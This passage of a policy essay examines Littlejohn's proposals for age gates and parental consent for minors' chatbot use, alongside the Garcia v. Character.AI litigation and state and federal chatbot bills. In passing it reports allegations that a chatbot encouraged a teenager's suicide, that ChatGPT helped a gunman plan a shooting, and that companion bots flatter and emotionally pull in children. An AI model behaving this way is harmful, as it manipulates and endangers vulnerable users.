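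Littlejohn does not mention a decision that is harder to reconcile with his view. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an Illinois case decided a month before Conway's order, the plaintiffs argued that game companies could fix harmful features without changing any content. The judge disagreed and, in a passage that FIRE quotes, compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that the book's content was unaffected. By that reasoning, a character's affectionate tone would be as much a part of the work as its plot.

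The refrigerator example fits some of Garcia's other claims better. An app conveys no message by failing to check a user's age or by lacking a way to report a problem. A court can hold a company responsible for these failures without deciding whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

### Littlejohn's account of the case

Littlejohn states as fact that Google "helped build the platform." Garcia alleged this, and Google denies it. After the ruling, a Google spokesman said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

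The two companies had close ties. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, before they left to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the startup with computing power, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Garcia also alleged that engineers had first built the model behind Character.AI at Google. Conway found her allegations sufficient to support claims that Google had made a component of the product and had knowingly assisted the startup's wrongdoing, but she did not find that they were true. Littlejohn's wording should therefore have included "allegedly," though the legal scholar Eric Goldman also writes without qualification, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that Character.AI "was developed in Google."

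He is more careful about Sewell's death, writing of the bot's "apparent encouragement." The last messages Conway quotes do not mention suicide, but Tech Justice Law says the bot had repeatedly steered earlier conversations back to it.

Strangely, Littlejohn never tells his readers in the column how Conway ruled. She had just refused to side with the company, partly because of the same doubts about AI that he raises. Yet he quotes her statement that speech communicates ideas and objects to it as if she had ruled the other way.

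### After the ruling

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE supported the request, as did two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway refused in July 2025, saying that the case would continue anyway and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations.

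In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and families who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports. The case settled, so no appeals court ruled on the speech question. Conway's order still stands, but other judges do not have to follow it.

In 2026 Littlejohn turned to another case, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. The comparison with video games is weaker here because ChatGPT was not playing a character from a television series. But people use ChatGPT to learn about politics, history and medicine, so a ruling that its answers are not speech would affect far more of what they read.

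Another suit may produce a ruling first. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Any appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which never heard Garcia's case.

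In the closest recent decision, which concerns social media, a federal judge in California again refused in August 2026 to block a state law that bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. The judge held that algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one. The ruling gives Littlejohn only limited support, because a chatbot writes its own replies, while a feed selects what other people have written.

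Character.AI is unlikely to be the company that settles whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (KQED, *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*) and set out to sell its assets, including users' chat histories. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a newly formed company backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, made an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its data. The judge approved the bid as the starting point for an auction on December 1.

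Forty-two state attorneys general tried to stop Character.AI's sale of user data. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Officials told Bell that it includes explicit conversations with children (*State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, 2026). The company says its privacy policy allows the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). It had earlier won the right in Florida to speak in court for the users whose conversations it is now trying to sell.

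## The rules Littlejohn proposes: age limits, parental consent and design

Littlejohn's proposals would regulate who can start using a chatbot, and mostly leave aside what it may say. A parent would decide for anyone under 18. In 2025 he asked for a barrier around generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request). In 2026 he argued for a general rule about online contracts, which would cover chatbots, games and social media.

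### The age gate of 2025

In his American Affairs essay *Beyond Safetyism*, Littlejohn proposes that no minor use generative AI without the consent and supervision of a parent, or of a teacher in a classroom. Lawmakers would lower this age gate only for companies that show they have designed their products to suit children.

He tests the boundary on a program that teaches math. If the program uses machine learning to find a student's weak points and choose problems to match, he thinks it should presumably stay outside the gate. If it has a "tutor bot" that answers the student in ordinary language, it falls inside. Both may adapt equally well to the student, so the conversation makes the difference, as his distinction between interface and capabilities would suggest.

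His other examples fit the distinction less well. He would gate image generators and writing software such as Grammarly, though few children will mistake these for friends. He presumably includes Grammarly because it can do a student's work, but so can a program that silently solves equations. Littlejohn admits that marginal cases will need careful attention. When critics object that the gate would cover Microsoft Word, which now includes the Copilot chatbot, he replies that this is exactly the problem. Microsoft had added Copilot to children's accounts through a Windows update without telling the parents who managed them.

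Littlejohn calls the proposal modest because it leaves out many issues, including catastrophic risks, job losses, biased decisions by algorithms, and adults who spend large sums on AI girlfriends.

Littlejohn complains at length about seductive interfaces, but he relies on incentives to change them instead of proposing rules for their design. He hopes companies that want young customers will build safer products to get the age limit lowered, much as manufacturers make go-karts for children too young to drive. He does not say who would judge a product safe or by what standard. A company might also find it cheaper to collect parents' consent than to redesign its chatbot.

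*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), goes further on design. It suggests that the state could require chatbots to have a default version that limits sycophancy and avoids personal pronouns and imitation empathy. Adults could create an account to use a more intimate version, while minors' accounts would block intimate features by default. The default version is close to the robotic assistant Littlejohn imagines, but it would be the default for adults too.

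Ambrose objects that "sycophancy" is too vague for a statute, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another fawning. She also cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. Her objection about vagueness is a serious one for anyone drafting a law. The study supports her case less, because Littlejohn's complaint is that people enjoy flattery that harms them.

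### Feasibility, skills and innovation

Littlejohn expects critics to say that an age gate cannot work online. He answers by citing Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote in 1997 that "zoning" the internet by age was acceptable in principle and that only the technology was missing. He says the technology now exists and that the Supreme Court accepted it in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is far easier for a law to survive than strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny asks whether a law serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary.

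In his 2025 essay, Littlejohn overstates this ruling, writing as if it gave states clear power to check adults' ages whenever they want to protect children online. The case concerned sexual material that states could already keep from minors, which does not include a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis. He is more careful in his 2026 brief for American Compass, where he says the states' authority is uncontested for obscene content but disputed elsewhere.

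Littlejohn answers the worry that children will miss out on AI skills by arguing that keeping them from driving does not make them unfit for a society full of cars. He says they can master more basic skills first, and parents can introduce AI when they think a child is ready. Ambrose rejects his comparison with alcohol and tobacco because those products always harm children, whereas chatbots vary. Her objection doesn't apply to the comparison with cars, which, like chatbots, vary and are useful. But states require teenagers to pass a driving test, while Littlejohn's rule would require only an adult's permission and supervision.

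He argues that constraints encourage innovation, and cites aircraft design in the Second World War. The example fits poorly because governments were buying those aircraft in enormous numbers, while an age gate would shrink the market for AI products. He is more persuasive when he says that an internet with age limits from the start might have produced more services made for children.

### Terms of service as contracts

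The 2026 brief *Age-Gating for Contract, not Content* starts from the terms of service that people accept when they open an account. Apple's terms state that they create a contract. Littlejohn argues that this is a real exchange even when an app is free, because users give their data in return. He cites an Instagram estimate that each teenage user is worth $270 over a lifetime. He concludes that a parent should have to act as "co-signer," since minors are not competent to make such contracts.

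The traditional rule does not go quite that far. Under the infancy doctrine, a minor's contract is voidable, so the child can back out of it. This gives a bank a good reason to ask for a parent's signature, but it does not forbid the bank to deal with the child. Littlejohn is therefore asking for something new. He quotes closer precedents from the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who notes that states have required parental consent for employment and medical services.

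Littlejohn likes the contract argument partly because it may avoid strict scrutiny, which courts tend to apply when a law restricts particular content. A rule about contracts would treat a Bible app and a companion app alike. He points out that courts have blocked most state laws limiting children's social media accounts because judges see a law aimed only at social media as a restriction on certain kinds of speech. A judge could see his 2025 proposal the same way, since it singles out generative AI. The contract rule looks safer in court, but it addresses chatbots much less directly.

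Requiring parental consent for app contracts raises its own constitutional problem, because buying a book is also a contract. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law even though it regulated sales and rentals to minors. Littlejohn quotes Justice Thomas's dissent, which denied that there is any right to speak to minors without going through their parents, but a dissent is not law. He could answer that California had singled out violent games, whereas his rule would apply to every app. That breadth is also a problem, because children would need permission to reach a great deal of harmless speech.

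### App stores and COPPA

Littlejohn's preferred model is the App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in Congress in May 2025. It has three main requirements:

- Apple's App Store and Google Play must keep data on each user's age category and link every account belonging to a minor to a parent's account.
- Each app's age rating must come with clear guidance for parents about what the app contains.
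- A parent must consent every time a minor wants to download an app or buy something inside one.

Apple and Google support a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act. Littlejohn says that it looks similar but makes almost everything voluntary, and that it would accept a child's stated age as verified. He wants Congress to reject it.

Ambrose opposes mandatory age checks for everyone because accurate ones can force adults to show identification, which some do not have. Littlejohn replies that app stores already hold age data and some methods can confirm age without giving an app any identifying information. He thinks app stores would rarely need anything more from a user.

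Ambrose's alternative is a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age, and the flag would work in browsers, which the App Store Accountability Act does not cover. But apps and websites would treat a child as an adult if the parents never switched the flag on. Ambrose and Littlejohn both want parents to decide, so they mainly disagree about what should happen when parents do nothing.

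For services outside the app stores, Littlejohn would rewrite COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law. It protects only children under 13 and applies to most general websites only if they actually know that a user is that young. Companies therefore ask for a date of birth and accept whatever the child types. Littlejohn would raise the age to at least 16, and ideally 18, and require a parent's consent for anyone younger. A company would be responsible if it should have known that a user was a minor. His version would also cover any platform that profits from minors' data, including AI systems that train on it.

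Littlejohn criticizes the House version of a reform called COPPA 2.0 for keeping the actual-knowledge standard and letting teenagers consent for themselves at 13. The Senate version has a stricter standard, but that may bring back the age checks that worry privacy groups. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation makes this argument about a different House bill in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). He says that if companies can be liable for failing to protect teenagers, most will have to collect more information about everyone's age.

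### A 14-year-old on a phone and a laptop

Suppose a 14-year-old wants to talk to characters on a companion service, first through its app and then on its website.

| Proposal | App on her phone | Website in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 age gate | The company would have to verify her age, perhaps through the app store, and a parent or teacher would consent | The same rule would apply, though Littlejohn leaves the method open |
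| App Store Accountability Act | Apple or Google would check her age category, and a parent would approve the download | No check and no consent |
| Littlejohn's COPPA reform | The company would need a parent's consent if it knew or should have known her age | The same |

If she gave a false birth date on the website, the current COPPA standard would usually protect the company. Under Littlejohn's version, her messages about ninth-grade homework might count as evidence that the company should have known her real age. A 16-year-old, as Adam Raine was when he died, would need a parent's consent only if Congress chose the higher limit of 18.

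Littlejohn thinks browsers matter less than apps. He cites figures that apps account for 94 percent of use on mobile devices, and that Instagram and TikTok get more than 90 percent of their traffic from them. But neither figure is about chatbots, which many children use for schoolwork and can easily open on a laptop. He adds that phone browsers come with parental controls, though a parent has to know about a site before blocking it.

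Once a parent agrees, neither proposal changes how the bot behaves. A character could still tell a child that it loves her, agree with whatever she says and urge her to come back. The 2025 version also calls for supervision, but hours of supervision are far harder to verify than consent. A consent requirement would still help some families. Sewell Setzer's parents, for example, would at least have learned that he wanted Character.AI when they were asked to approve the download.

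Age checks may also send children to worse chatbots. Scholars at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argue this in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025). After Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. The scholars fear that children shut out of mainstream chatbots will turn to foreign providers or to models they run on their own computers.

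They also point out that pornography laws typically apply to sites where at least a third of the content is sexual, a test that makes no sense for a chatbot that writes each reply on the spot. Littlejohn's contract rule avoids this second problem because nobody has to classify what the chatbot says, but it does not solve the first.

### The Texas law in court

Texas, Utah and Louisiana passed versions of the App Store Accountability Act in 2025. That December, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law before it took effect. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and refuse entry to minors without a parent's consent (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

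Littlejohn complains that Judge Pitman almost ignored the argument about contracts. Pitman treated the law as a restriction on content because it exempts apps that need no account or that give access to public services. Littlejohn calls these exemptions narrow and notes that the federal bill leaves them out. He predicted that Texas would win on appeal.

So far events favor him. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law during the appeal because it thought the state would probably show that Pitman had been wrong, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026) reports that Texas then defended the law in terms much like Littlejohn's, saying it lets parents review "commercial transactions" with their children. On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to step in. It gave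 no reasons, so the refusal is little evidence of how the justices would rule on the law itself. The Fifth Circuit planned to hear the appeal in early August, and Texas may enforce the law until the court decides.

### Chatbot bills in the states and Congress

Most state chatbot laws take a different approach from Littlejohn's. Legislators in 34 states introduced roughly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many follow a 2025 California law, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is not human, suggest a break every three hours and avoid sexually explicit material. Such laws regulate how the chatbot behaves after sign-up, which a consent rule does not. But JCOTS warns that the laws' long lists of exemptions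 may leave out mainstream chatbots, and that state attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce them.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026, voting to ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature, and California's governor had vetoed a similar ban. Neither bill would let parents consent to their child's use, as Littlejohn's proposal would.

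The GUARD Act, Senator Hawley's federal bill, would also ban minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would instead let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Littlejohn's brief mentions neither bill. The federal proposal closest to his parental consent rule was Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, which would have barred minors from AI companions unless a parent registered the account. In July 2026 Husted replaced it with a version that lets users report their own age, a change Ambrose welcomed.

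The House passed a broader bill, the KIDS Act, in June by 267 votes to 117. It would require parental controls for chatbots and let states keep stricter laws, but its sponsors had removed language requiring verifiable parental consent. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing bills, some of which also cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

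Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that the House and Senate were still divided in October, mainly over whether platforms should have a legal duty to prevent certain harms to children. The KIDS Act also left out a bill, apparently the Parents Over Platforms Act, that would have app stores send age signals to apps and let parents block downloads. So neither app-store proposal has become federal law.

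### Do companies enforce their own age limits?

In 2025 Littlejohn presented his proposed age gate as a way of holding companies to their own rules. OpenAI said on its help page that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13 and that older minors needed a parent's consent. But he found that signing up took about twenty seconds and that the process neither verified age nor obtained consent. He concluded that the companies considered their own products unsafe for minors, but the page he quoted allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT with permission.

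Part of Littlejohn's complaint is now out of date. OpenAI uses a model to predict from users' behavior which of them are under 18, and gives those users a restricted version. Adults mistaken for minors can verify their age with a selfie. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, but linking is optional, so OpenAI still does not collect the parental consent it required on its help page.

Character.AI made a bigger change in 2025, when it banned open-ended chats for minors. Google now lets children under 13 use its chatbot only through an account that a parent controls. Its safeguards also keep the chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors or acting as their companion. Littlejohn had hoped an age gate would encourage companies to change what their chatbots will do with a child, and these companies did so without a federal one.

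They can also reverse such changes, and outsiders know little about how well the safeguards work. JCOTS reports that Common Sense Media still rates the chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI as a high or unacceptable risk.
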